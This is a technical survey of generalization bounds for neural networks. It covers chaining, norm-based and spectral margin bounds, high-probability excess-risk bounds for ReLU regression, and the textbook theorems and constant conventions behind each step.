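Dudley's method, called chaining, uses a sequence of covers with radii ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 1/2, ε₃ = 1/4 and so on. Let f_k be the function nearest to f in the k-th cover. If F contains the zero function, we can take f₁ = 0 and write f as the sum of the steps f_(k+1) − f_k plus a small remainder. Each step has root mean square at most ε_k + ε_(k+1) = 3ε_(k+1), and there are at most N(ε_(k+1))² different steps. By Massart's lemma, they contribute at most 6ε_(k+1)·√(log N(ε_(k+1))/n). The finer covers contain more functions,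 but their steps are shorter. Comparing the sum with an integral gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ inf over α > 0 of {4α + (12/√n)·∫_α^1 √(log N(ε)) dε}.

When log N(ε) is p·log(K/ε) for some K, chaining improves on the bound from a single cover by only a factor of order √(log n). The improvement is much larger when log N(ε) = R/ε², as in the norm-based covers below. A single cover then gives a bound of order (R/n)^(1/4), while chaining gives √(R/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

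*Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) replaces the logarithm of the covering number with a rate-distortion function, the least information needed to describe a randomly chosen member of the class to within a given mean-square error. For Gaussian processes, the resulting integral is accurate up to a constant, even where Dudley's is not. Liu applies it to Sobolev ellipsoids, which are sets of sequences with a prescribed rate of decay, and to their images under Lipschitz maps. A bound for neural networks would require estimating the rate-distortion function for a network class.

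### Peeling off the layers

Norm-based bounds limit the size of the weights instead of their number. Consider networks without biases whose weight matrices A₁, …, A_L have Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at most M₁, …, M_L. Let M = M₁⋯M_L, and suppose every input x satisfies ‖x‖ ≤ 1.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity by removing one layer at a time. Let a(x) be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

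sup Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ≤ M_L · sup ‖Σᵢ σᵢ a(xᵢ)‖.

For ReLU, the norm on the right is largest when a single row of A_(L−1) has norm M_(L−1) and all other rows are zero. This leaves the absolute value of a sum involving only one unit. Treating its positive and negative parts separately introduces a factor of 2, and the contraction lemma then removes the activation. Repeating this for each layer gives a bound of order 2^L·M/√n. With ten layers, the factor 2^L is 1,024, even if every norm is 1.

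Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced this factor by peeling inside an exponential. Write S for Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ). Jensen's inequality gives, for every λ > 0,

E[sup S] ≤ (1/λ)·log E[sup exp(λS)].

Each layer still doubles the expectation, but the doubling now happens inside the logarithm:

n·Rad_S(F) ≤ (1/λ)·log(2^L · E[exp(λM·‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖)]).

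The factor 2^L therefore adds only L·log(2)/λ. Flipping one sign changes M·‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ by at most 2M, so the exponential bound from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality applies, this time to the random signs. The mean of this quantity is at most M√n, and its fluctuations add at most λM²n/2. The best λ then gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ M·(1 + √(2L·log 2))/√n.

For ten layers, the factor is 4.7 instead of 1,024. Later work refines the dependence on depth. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaces the L under the square root with a sum that has one term per layer. Each term is at most 1, and the sum can stay bounded as the network gets deeper. For function spaces built from deep networks, *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) obtains a factor of about √L in almost all cases if the activation has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and about L otherwise.

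The product M is harder to remove. If every layer has norm 2, then M = 2^L, so the bound still grows exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues prove that a bound must generally depend on this product if we know only the norms of the individual layers. They also prove a bound that does not depend explicitly on depth, assuming that M is bounded and the product of the layers' spectral norms is not too small. Some layer must then be close to a matrix of rank one, so a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable approximates the whole network. But this bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

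### Spectral norms and margins

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. It is never larger than the Frobenius norm and can be smaller by a factor of up to √W. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) use the spectral norm in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* to control how errors spread through a network.

The covering argument handles one layer at a time, approximating the layer's output by an average of k simple terms, each involving a single entry of the weight matrix. The error falls like 1/√k, so accuracy ε needs k of order 1/ε². There are at most 2W² choices for each term, so the width W affects the logarithm of the covering number only through log(2W²). Each later layer multiplies the error by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix, instead of the worst-case factor B(W + 1) in the grid argument.

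Let sⱼ be the spectral norm of Aⱼ and rⱼ the sum of the lengths of its rows. The margin of an example is the output for the correct label minus the largest other output. With Dudley's integral, the method gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ, for all networks and all ρ > 0 at once. The error rate is at most the share of training examples with margin at most ρ, plus a confidence term, plus a term of order

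s₁⋯s_L · ((r₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (r_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2) / (ρ√n),

up to logarithmic factors. A union bound over a grid of norms and margins means that we don't have to fix either before training. We can also measure rⱼ from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input.

When the reference is zero, each ratio rⱼ/sⱼ is at least 1, so the sum contributes a factor of at least L^(3/2). The constants are also large. With two layers of width 100, s₁s₂ = 1, ρ = 1 and the smallest possible ratios, the version with explicit constants gives a complexity term of 99 at n = 10,000. The term falls below 1 only at about 460 million examples.

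The bound is more useful for comparisons. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images with both correct and random labels. The product of spectral norms closely followed the difference between test and training error, except that it kept growing after this difference had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed the growth. The VC dimension can't distinguish the two cases, because the architecture is the same in both.

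### A two-layer network by both methods

Return to the network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

The network has 1,100 weights and no biases. Its hidden matrix has Frobenius norm at most 5 and its output vector v has norm at most 1, so M = 5. As in the earlier linear example, ‖x‖ ≤ 1 and the loss is min(1, |f(x) − y|).

With one hidden layer, peeling doubles the bound only once, so Rad_S(F) ≤ 2M/√n. This is slightly better than the general formula, which gives 2.7M/√n. Contraction and symmetrisation then give

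E[Z] ≤ 4M/√n = 0.2 at n = 10,000.

To count weights, we cover the same class, using Euclidean lengths in place of the largest entries. Changing v by a vector of length η changes the output by at most 5η, and changing the hidden matrix by Frobenius norm η changes it by at most η. A ball of radius r in k dimensions has a cover of radius η with at most (1 + 2r/η)^k members. Allowing an error of ε/2 for each part gives log N(ε) ≤ 1,100·log(1 + 4M/ε). Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves the complexity unchanged and makes the root mean square at most 1/2. A single cover then yields

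E[Z] ≤ 2ε + √(2,200·log(1 + 4M/ε)/n).

The table uses the best ε in each row and replaces 1,100 by the actual number of weights.

| Hidden units | M | n | E[Z], counting weights | E[Z], using norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.145 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.162 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 0.178 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 0.020 |

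The norm bound is proportional to M and does not depend on the number of weights. The counting bound grows like √p but depends on M only through a logarithm. With 100 hidden units and a million examples, the norm bound is smaller when M is below about 40.

Dudley's integral would not improve the counting column at these sizes. In the row with M = 5 and n = 1,000,000 for 100 hidden units, it gives 0.86 instead of 0.145, because its constant of 12 outweighs the logarithmic factor it removes. For the zero-one loss, we can instead apply Massart's lemma to the bound on Π(n), which gives E[Z] ≤ 0.216 for 100 hidden units and a million examples, with no limit on the weights.

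### Measuring distance from the starting weights

The last row of the table is calculated with M fixed at 5, even though the network is a hundred times wider. With standard starting weights, M grows with width even before training. Kaiming initialisation draws each weight with variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The hidden matrix then has norm about √(2W) and the output vector about √2, so M is about 2√W. At W = 10,000, M is about 200, and the norm bound for a million examples is 0.8 instead of 0.02.

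Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far the hidden weights move from their starting values wⱼ⁰. Their measure is the path norm

κ = Σⱼ |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most ‖v‖ times the Frobenius distance the hidden matrix has moved. κ is smaller than this product by a factor of √W if all output weights have equal size and only one hidden unit moves.

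The proof groups the hidden units by how far they have moved, with each group covering distances up to twice those of the one before, and bounds the complexity of all groups together. The resulting complexity bound has a term of order κ·√(log W)/√n, with κ at its largest value in the class, and another that depends on the hidden layer's outputs at the starting weights:

(‖v‖/n)·√(Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, ⟨wⱼ⁰, xᵢ⟩)²).

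Suppose W = 10,000, d = 10, n = 1,000,000, ‖x‖ = 1 and ‖v‖ is at most √2, and training moves the hidden matrix by at most 1 in Frobenius norm. The published constants then give an upper bound on E[Z] of about 0.13, compared with 0.81 when we measure norms from zero and 1.25 or more when we count weights. Lei and Xie also obtain bounds below 1 for trained two-layer networks with far more weights than examples.

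About 0.09 of the 0.13 comes from the starting weights. With this initialisation, their contribution grows like √(W/d), so the bound still depends on the width. A sharper analysis of the same class can reduce this contribution only by a constant factor, because Lei and Xie's lower bound for ReLU networks contains the same term divided by 2√2.

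## How is a high-probability excess-risk bound for a ReLU network put together?

Suppose a ReLU network of suitable size nearly minimises the empirical squared loss, the outcomes are bounded, and the target function is β-smooth in d dimensions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's excess risk is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + log(1/δ)/n, up to powers of log n. A well-known theorem gives the same rate in n for the expected excess risk, and its proof includes most of the argument needed for the high-probability bound.

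### An oracle inequality for the mean

*Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) studies outcomes of the form y = f_ref(x) + noise, where x lies in [0, 1]^d, f_ref is the true regression function and the noise is standard normal. A function is β-smooth if it has bounded derivatives of every order below β, and those of the highest such order do not change too abruptly. For β = 2, the first derivatives are bounded and Lipschitz.

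The central result is an oracle inequality, which compares the risk of the learned predictor with the lowest risk in the class. Suppose that f_ref and all members of F take values in [0, M], with M ≥ 1, and let N(ε) ≥ 3 be the covering number of F. For squared loss and any a and ε in (0, 1],

E[R(f̂)] − R_min ≤ (1 + a)²·[R(f⋆) − R_min + M²(18 log N(ε) + 72)/(an) + 32Mε + Δ].

Here Δ is the mean optimisation error, which is the gap between R_n(f̂) and the lowest empirical risk in F, averaged over samples. The complexity term is of order log N(ε)/n, without a square root, so the inequality already gives a fast rate.

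Schmidt-Hieber applies it to networks in which at most s weights are non-zero and none exceeds 1 in absolute value. Let V be the product, over all layers including the input and output, of the number of units plus one. There are at most V^s ways to choose the positions of the non-zero weights, and a grid covers their values, so that

log N(ε) ≤ (s + 1)·log(2LV²/ε).

The number of non-zero weights therefore acts as the dimension of the class, and the total number of possible weights enters only through a logarithm.

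### The tail bound inside the proof

The proof compares the squared distance between f̂ and f_ref on the training inputs with the same distance on a ghost sample x′₁, …, x′ₙ. Let f₁, …, f_N be the members of the cover, and let

g_j(i) = (f_j(x′ᵢ) − f_ref(x′ᵢ))² − (f_j(xᵢ) − f_ref(xᵢ))².

Each g_j(i) has mean zero and is at most 4M² in absolute value. Its variance is at most 8M²r_j², where r_j is the root-mean-square distance between f_j and f_ref or √(log N/n), whichever is larger. Dividing by r_j allows distant functions to fluctuate more than close ones. This has the effect of localisation, without explicit shells. Let T be the largest value of |Σᵢ g_j(i)|/(r_j M) over the cover. Bernstein's inequality for each j, followed by a union bound, gives

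Pr(T ≥ t) ≤ 2N·exp(−3t√(log N)/(16√n)) for t ≥ 6√(n log N).

This is already a high-probability statement. Schmidt-Hieber then integrates it over t to obtain

E[T] ≤ 6√(n log N) + (32/3)·√(n/log N).

If we instead set the tail bound equal to δ, we find that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

T ≤ 6√(n log N) + (16/3)·√(n/log N)·log(2/δ).

For n = 10,000 and log N = 1,000, the bound on the mean is 19,007 and the high-probability bound at δ = 0.01 is 19,063, which is 0.3% larger. The union bound over the cover accounts for nearly all of both numbers.

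### What else has to change

Other steps of the proof also use expectations. For a bound on one training sample, we can drop the ghost sample and compare the training average with the true mean directly. Bernstein's inequality also applies to this comparison.

The noise can correlate with the learned predictor. For each of the N members of the cover, this correlation, suitably scaled, is a standard normal variable given the inputs. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the mean of the largest squared value by 3 log N + 1. For a single sample, we can instead bound all N values in magnitude by √(2 log(2N/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. The fluctuation of the fixed competitor f⋆ drops out of the expected bound, but here we must bound it separately with Bernstein's inequality.

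The optimisation error is harder to handle because Δ is defined as an expectation. As with the excess risk of learner B, the mean can be small even if one run in a hundred has a large error. No concentration inequality for the class can remove this problem, because it comes from the optimiser.

The remedy is to assume a bound on the optimisation error of the actual run. Fan and Gu (2022) make this assumption in *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression*, and the optimisation error appears as a separate term in their high-probability bound. If the assumption fails with probability δ′, over samples and seeds together, the total failure probability is at most δ + δ′.

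### Building the bound on one sample

For bounded outcomes, we can assemble a complete bound with explicit constants. Suppose that |y| ≤ M, and truncate the output of every network to [−M, M]. As before, h_f is the excess loss of f relative to f_ref, with mean R(f) − R_min. Write

- H_n(f) = R_n(f) − R_n(f_ref) for the sample average of h_f,
- A = R(f⋆) − R_min for the approximation error,
- ω for the optimisation error on the observed sample.

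The basic inequality compares f̂ with f⋆, since f_ref usually lies outside F:

H_n(f̂) ≤ H_n(f⋆) + ω.

The next step is to bound H_n(f⋆). Its mean is A, and the variance of h_f⋆ is at most 16M²A by the Bernstein condition for squared loss. Since f⋆ is fixed, Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2 and t = log(2/δ),

H_n(f⋆) ≤ A + √(32M²At/n) + 8M²t/(3n) ≤ (3/2)A + (56/3)M²t/n.

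The second inequality uses 2√(xy) ≤ x + y with x = A/2 and y = 16M²t/n. Hoeffding's inequality would instead add a term of order 1/√n, which is too large for the fast rate even if A is tiny.

Now consider the members of the cover. The Bernstein condition relative to f_ref holds for them too, without any need for convexity. We also don't need to divide the class into shells, since the cover is finite and Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of each member alone. Let u = log(2N(ε)/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every f_j satisfies

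E[h_fj] ≤ H_n(f_j) + √(32M²·E[h_fj]·u/n) + 8M²u/(3n) ≤ H_n(f_j) + ½E[h_fj] + (56/3)M²u/n.

Moving ½E[h_fj] to the left and doubling gives

E[h_fj] ≤ 2H_n(f_j) + (112/3)M²u/n.

Some f_j lies within ε of f̂, and replacing one by the other changes the loss by at most 4Mε at every point. This happens once on the left and twice on the right, which adds 12Mε. Combining everything, with probability at least 1 − δ,

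R(f̂) − R_min ≤ 3A + 2ω + 12Mε + (112/3)·M²·[log N(ε) + 2 log(2/δ)]/n.

The confidence term is of order log(1/δ)/n and does not multiply the complexity. The approximation error A has a factor of 3, so the bound does not show that f̂ is nearly as good as f⋆ when A is large. The bound is useful when the network can be large enough to make A small.

### Choosing the size of the network

A larger network reduces A but increases log N(ε). The best size depends on how well a network with s non-zero weights can approximate a β-smooth function. Schmidt-Hieber places about k grid points in the cube [0, 1]^d and builds a network that approximates a Taylor polynomial around each one. Deep ReLU networks can do this because they can multiply two numbers with an error that falls exponentially with depth. With depth of order log n and s of order k log n, the largest approximation error is of order k^(−β/d)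 for the values of k needed here. The approximation error in the risk, A, is of the order of this error squared, k^(−2β/d).

Set ε = 1/n and let the width grow no faster than a power of n. Then log V is of order log² n, so log N(1/n) is of order k log³ n. Ignoring logarithms, the two competing terms are k^(−2β/d) and k/n, which are equal at k = n^(d/(2β+d)). Hence, for δ ≤ 1/2 and a constant C that does not depend on n or δ,

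R(f̂) − R_min ≤ C·[n^(−2β/(2β+d))·log³ n + log(1/δ)/n] + 2ω

with probability at least 1 − δ. Schmidt-Hieber obtains the same power of n and the same log³ n for the mean, and proves that no estimator can improve on the power of n in the worst case.

Without localisation, the complexity term would be of order √(k/n) instead of k/n, and the best choice of k would give a rate of n^(−2β/(4β+d)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this rate is 0.046 for β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, compared with 0.01 for the localised rate.

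### A published theorem with high probability

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, prove a bound of this type for ReLU networks with unbounded weights. They assume that

- the examples are independent, with outcomes in [−M, M] and continuously distributed inputs in [−1, 1]^d,
- the target and its weak derivatives up to an integer order β are at most 1 in absolute value,
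- f̂ minimises the empirical risk exactly over all networks of the given architecture whose outputs are at most 2M in absolute value.

The loss must be Lipschitz, and the excess risk must lie between two constant multiples of the mean squared distance from the target. Squared and logistic loss both qualify. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared distance between f̂ and the target is at most a constant times

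pL·log p·log n/n + (log log n + log(1/δ))/n + α²,

where α is the largest error of the best approximating network. For an architecture designed to approximate smooth functions, this becomes

n^(−2β/(2β+d))·log⁴ n + (log log n + log(1/δ))/n.

Because the weights are unbounded, Farrell and colleagues use covers based on the pseudo-dimension, which measure distance only on the sample. They therefore show that, for functions beyond a critical distance from the target, the distance on the sample is at most twice the true distance. Then they divide the class into shells whose radii double. If f̂ lies in an outer shell, concentration within that shell implies that it lies in the next one inwards, and they repeat the argument until they reach the innermost ball.

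The term log log n comes from this repetition. The proof uses l shells, where l is of order log n, and the bound fails with probability at most 6l·e^(−t). To bring this down to δ, t must be log(1/δ) + log(6l). At n = 10,000 and M = 1 there are six shells, so log(6l) is log 36, or about 3.6.

For standard fully connected networks, the theorem gives only the rate n^(−β/(β+d))·log⁸ n. The specialised architecture has connections that skip layers, and a fully connected network needs additional units to carry the same values through each layer. Its width is therefore of order k, up to logarithms, which gives about k² weights. Balancing k²/n against k^(−2β/d) gives the slower rate. For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, this rate is 0.046 without the logarithmic factor, compared with 0.01 for the specialised architecture.

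Farrell and colleagues note that a better approximation theorem would improve this rate without changing their statistical argument. Fan and Gu use such a theorem for fully connected networks. In their model, a few unobserved factors drive many observed inputs, and the target is a function of those factors. Apart from the error from estimating the factors, their bound has the optimal power of n and a confidence term of order log(1/δ)/n. It also allows noise with Gaussian-type tails instead of requiring bounded outcomes.

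### Which term dominates?

Suppose β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, with all constants and logarithms of n set to 1 for now. The rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) is then n^(−1/2).

The table also includes additive targets, which are sums of four β-smooth functions, each of one variable. For these, Schmidt-Hieber proves the rate n^(−2β/(2β+1)), or n^(−4/5) here. The high-probability argument still applies because only the approximation step is different.

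| Target | δ | Rate term | log(1/δ)/n | Sum | Markov, from the rate term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any β-smooth function | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 1 |
| Any β-smooth function | 0.000001 | 0.0100 | 0.0014 | 0.0114 | 10,000 |
| Additive | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.06 |
| Additive | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 631 |

For a general smooth function, the rate term dominates at both values of δ. The confidence term would equal it only at log(1/δ) = 100, or δ of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For an additive function, the two terms are similar at δ = 0.01, and the confidence term is larger at δ = 0.000001.

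The logarithms make the bound considerably larger. At n = 10,000, log³ n is 781, so the first rate term, n^(−1/2)·log³ n, is 7.8 even with a constant of 1. It falls below 1 only at about 24 million examples, or about 200 billion if the factor is log⁴ n.

We can also evaluate the bound with explicit constants for a specific network. We set M = 1/2, so that the squared loss never exceeds 1. At n = 10,000, the confidence term is then 0.010 for δ = 0.01 and 0.027 for δ = 0.000001. A fully connected network with three affine layers, width 100 and four inputs has 10,701 weights. If we use the earlier grid cover and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, the complexity term falls below 1 only at about 3 million examples. At 100 million examples, the complexity term is 0.033 and the confidence term for δ = 0.000001 is 0.000003.

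The constants in the approximation theorem are larger still. Schmidt-Hieber's formula guarantees that 5 × 10¹³ non-zero weights are enough to approximate any 2-smooth function of four inputs, with smoothness constant 1, to within 0.1 everywhere. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise the constants, and a particular target may need far fewer weights. The theorem explains how the error scales with n, but it does not indicate what size of network to train.

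### Recent results, and why many stop at the mean

For classification, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, determine the best possible rate under the margin condition. ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), reach it up to logarithms. If the probability of label 1 is a β-smooth function of d inputs and the margin exponent is α, the excess classification error is of order

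n^(−β(α+1)/(β(α+2)+d)).

For β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, this rate is 0.1 at α = 0 and 0.025 at α = 1. The result also covers compositions of simpler functions, where the rate depends on the number of variables in each component instead of d. It bounds the excess risk of an empirical risk minimiser only in expectation.

Reisach, Luedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Conditional Density Estimation Into a Single Nonparametric Regression Task*, prove a high-probability bound. Their aim is to estimate the whole distribution of y given x, not only its mean. For each example they draw random values y′ and compute a kernel score, which is large when y′ is close to the observed y. They then fit a regression of the score on x and y′. Adapting a theorem from Koltchinskii's 2011 monograph, they show that for kernel bandwidth h the excess risk exceeds a constant multiple of

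1/(h²√n) + t/(h²n)

with probability at most e^(1−t), when h is small. The confidence term has the fast form t/n, but the leading term shrinks only like 1/√n. The theorem also requires an exact minimiser over a closed convex class, which excludes the networks of one fixed architecture.

Many authors bound only the expected excess risk, partly because the optimal rate is defined in terms of expectations. Zhang and colleagues take an estimator's largest expected excess risk over all distributions that satisfy their assumptions, and compare it with the smallest value that any estimator can achieve. A matching upper bound in expectation is therefore enough to show that the estimator achieves the optimal rate. A high-probability bound for every δ would also be enough, since integrating its tail gives the same rate for the mean, but the proof has to track more terms.

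Expectations also allow Schmidt-Hieber to treat any training method through the single number Δ and to prove a lower bound:

E[R(f̂)] − R_min ≥ (1 − a)²Δ − M²(18 log N(ε) + 76)/(an) − 38Mε.

When the complexity term is small, a training method with a large mean optimisation error therefore has a large expected excess risk.

Farrell and colleagues need more than a bound on the mean error because they use the fitted network in a second calculation, such as estimating the average effect of a medical treatment or a mailing campaign. They use the same data for both steps, so they bound the network's error on the training inputs as well as on new ones. The second calculation requires a root-mean-square error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Their rate for fully connected networks meets this requirement only if β > d, which excludes the case β = 2, d = 4.

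### The assumption of near-exact minimisation

All of these rates require a predictor that minimises the empirical risk exactly or almost exactly, but none of the theorems proves that gradient descent finds one. In the example with β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, ω is no larger than the rate term only if it is at most about 0.01. For sparse networks, exact minimisation also involves choosing which weights are non-zero from an enormous number of combinations. Schmidt-Hieber cites a heuristic argument that the local minima of large networks have nearly the lowest possible training loss, but leaves a rigorous bound open.

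We usually can't measure ω, because we don't know the lowest empirical risk in the class. An exception is a network with zero training loss, for which ω = 0. But the inequality for the cover then shows that the guarantee is weak. If R_n(f̂) = 0, then H_n(f̂) = −R_n(f_ref), and since the excess risk cannot be negative,

2R_n(f_ref) ≤ 12Mε + (112/3)M²u/n

with probability at least 1 − δ/2. R_n(f_ref) is the average squared noise in the sample, and the right-hand side is part of the final bound on the excess risk. When a network fits noisy outcomes perfectly, the bound is therefore at least about twice the noise variance, even with ω = 0.

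## Which textbook theorems supply each step?

*Concentration inequalities* by Boucheron and colleagues supplies five of the seven steps used so far: the deviation of a fixed predictor, the deviation of the supremum, its variance-sensitive form, symmetrisation and contraction. Localisation and bounds on network complexity come from other books. The books follow different conventions, so combining their theorems without converting them can give a bound that is too large or false.

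The table below also uses two introductions to machine learning, *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) and *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (second edition, 2018). Two more advanced sources are Wainwright's *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2019) and Giné and Nickl's *Mathematical Foundations of Infinite-Dimensional Statistical Models* (2016). The last two sources are Anthony and Bartlett's *Neural Network Learning* (1999) and *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* by Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk (2002).

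| Step | Theorem | Assumptions | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed predictor | Boucheron and colleagues, Theorem 2.8 (Hoeffding) and equation 2.10 (Bernstein) | Independent terms, in intervals [aᵢ, bᵢ] or at most b | A sum exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²) or exp(−t²/(2(v + bt/3))), where v is the sum of second moments |
| Supremum | Boucheron and colleagues, Theorems 6.2 and 12.1 | Independent terms, in [aᵢ, bᵢ] for every function | exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²) for the supremum of the sums |
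| Supremum, using the variance | Boucheron and colleagues, Theorem 12.5; Giné and Nickl, Theorem 3.3.9 | Identically distributed terms with mean zero, at most 1; countable class | exp(−t²/(2(v + t/3))), where v is the largest variance of a sum plus twice the mean of the supremum |
| Mean of the supremum | Boucheron and colleagues, Lemma 11.4; Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, Lemma 26.2 | Independent terms | Twice the Rademacher complexity |
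| Contraction | Boucheron and colleagues, Theorem 11.6; Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, Lemma 26.9; Mohri and colleagues, Lemma 5.7 | L-Lipschitz loss | Factor L, or 2L with absolute values |
| Localisation | Wainwright, Theorem 13.5; Györfi and colleagues, Theorem 11.4 | Gaussian noise and a star-shaped class; or bounded outcomes and predictors | See below |
| Network complexity | Anthony and Bartlett, Theorem 12.2; Wainwright, Theorem 5.22 (Dudley) | Values in [0, B], pseudo-dimension v ≤ n; or known covering numbers | At most (enB/(εv))^v functions in a cover on the sample; factor 12/√n before the entropy integral |

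Several other books develop localisation further. Koltchinskii's *Oracle Inequalities in Empirical Risk Minimization and Sparse Recovery Problems* (2011) extends the fixed-point method to penalised learners. Massart's *Concentration Inequalities and Model Selection* (2007) uses concentration to choose among classes of different sizes. Van de Geer's *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000) divides the class into shells and applies chaining in each. Steinwart and Christmann's *Support Vector Machines* (2008) applies Talagrand's inequality to kernel methods.

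Theorem numbers copied from research papers need checking. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) cites the Efron–Stein inequality as both Theorem 3.20 and Theorem 3.1 of Boucheron and colleagues, and its own list assigns 3.20 to a different result.

### Sums, ranges and absolute values

Boucheron and colleagues state Bousquet's inequality for the sum S = nZ. In the earlier example with n = 10,000, σ² = 0.01 and E[Z] = 0.001, the variance of a sum is 100 and E[S] is 10, so v = 120. At δ = 0.01, S then exceeds its mean by at most 34.8, and dividing by n gives the same 0.0035 as before. Putting the per-example values 0.01 and 0.001 into the formula for sums and then dividing by n gives 0.0002, which is about 19 times too small.

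The term added to 2 Rad_n also depends on the range a theorem assumes for the losses. For losses in [0, 1], Theorem 3.3 of Mohri and colleagues adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.015 in this example. Wainwright's Theorem 4.10 and the Lean theorem of Sonoda and colleagues instead assume that functions have absolute value at most b, and add b√(2 log(1/δ)/n), which is 0.030 with b = 1. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss allows b = 1/2 and brings the term back to 0.015, but both theorems define Rademacher complexity with absolute values, so the shift can increase 2 Rad_n by up to 0.008. Theorem 26.5 of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also assumes a bound on the absolute value, but has log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ), which gives 0.033 with b = 1.

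Bousquet's inequality can be false if b bounds only the functions themselves, not their differences from their means. Ohn and Kim quote it with b = B for functions between −B and B, without requiring mean zero, so these differences can be as large as 2B. For example, let g be −1 with probability 0.00001 and +1 otherwise. About 3.8 in a million samples of 10,000 examples contain the value −1 at least four times. The sum of the differences E[g] − g(zᵢ) is then at least 7.8, but the formula with b = 1 gives a bound of only 7.3 at that probability. The correct choice, b = 2, gives 11.5. This correction changes the constants in Ohn and Kim's results but not the rates.

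### One-sided and two-sided suprema

The supremum Z has no absolute value, but many papers bound the supremum of |R(f) − R_n(f)|. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) and *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both state Bousquet's inequality with the absolute value. This two-sided form follows from the one-sided version if we add the negative of every function to the class. The functions must then be bounded below as well as above, and the mean in the formula becomes the mean of the two-sided supremum.

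These means differ even for a single predictor. The one-sided mean is zero, whereas the two-sided mean is about 0.8σ/√n, or 0.004 for a loss with variance 1/4 and n = 10,000. Combining a two-sided concentration inequality with a one-sided bound on the mean would therefore be wrong. This mistake can happen with Dudley's bound, for example, because Sonoda and colleagues prove it only for the complexity without absolute values. For the corresponding Gaussian quantity, Zhang and colleagues give a constant of 12√2 without absolute values and 24√2 with them.

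An exercise by Boucheron and colleagues shows that the factor of 2 in the two-sided contraction lemma is necessary. It uses two examples and two functions, one equal to 1 on both examples and the other equal to −1 on both. The signed sums are σ₁ + σ₂ and its negative, so the largest absolute value has mean 1. Replacing each value a on the second example only by −|a|, a 1-Lipschitz change, turns the signed sums into σ₁ − σ₂ and −σ₁ − σ₂. One of these always has absolute value 2, so the mean doubles. Without absolute values, the mean of the larger sum is 1 both before and after the change.

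The name "contraction" can also mislead, because Theorem 6.6.1 in Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (second edition, 2025) is about multiplying the terms of a random sum by bounded numbers. It can't be used to replace a Lipschitz loss by the prediction. Vershynin leaves contraction for random processes to the exercises of the following chapter.

### The constant in front of the mean

To remove E[Z] from under the square root, some authors accept a larger multiple of it outside. Ohn and Kim use

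Z ≤ 2E[Z] + σ√(2t/n) + 4bt/(3n).

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* bounds Z − E[Z] by (4/3)(E[Z] + σ√(2t/n) + bt/n), so the coefficient of E[Z] in the bound on Z is 7/3. The next table gives the resulting bounds on Z for n = 10,000, δ = 0.01, b = 1 and σ² = 0.01, with the same E[Z] in every row.

| Form | E[Z] = 0.001 | E[Z] = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet, coefficient 1 | 0.0045 | 0.114 |
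| Coefficient 2 | 0.0056 | 0.204 |
| Coefficient 7/3 | 0.0070 | 0.238 |

The simplification loosens the bound only slightly when the mean is small, but nearly doubles it when the mean dominates. Symmetrisation then adds another factor of 2, so a coefficient of 2 on E[Z] becomes 4 on the Rademacher complexity.

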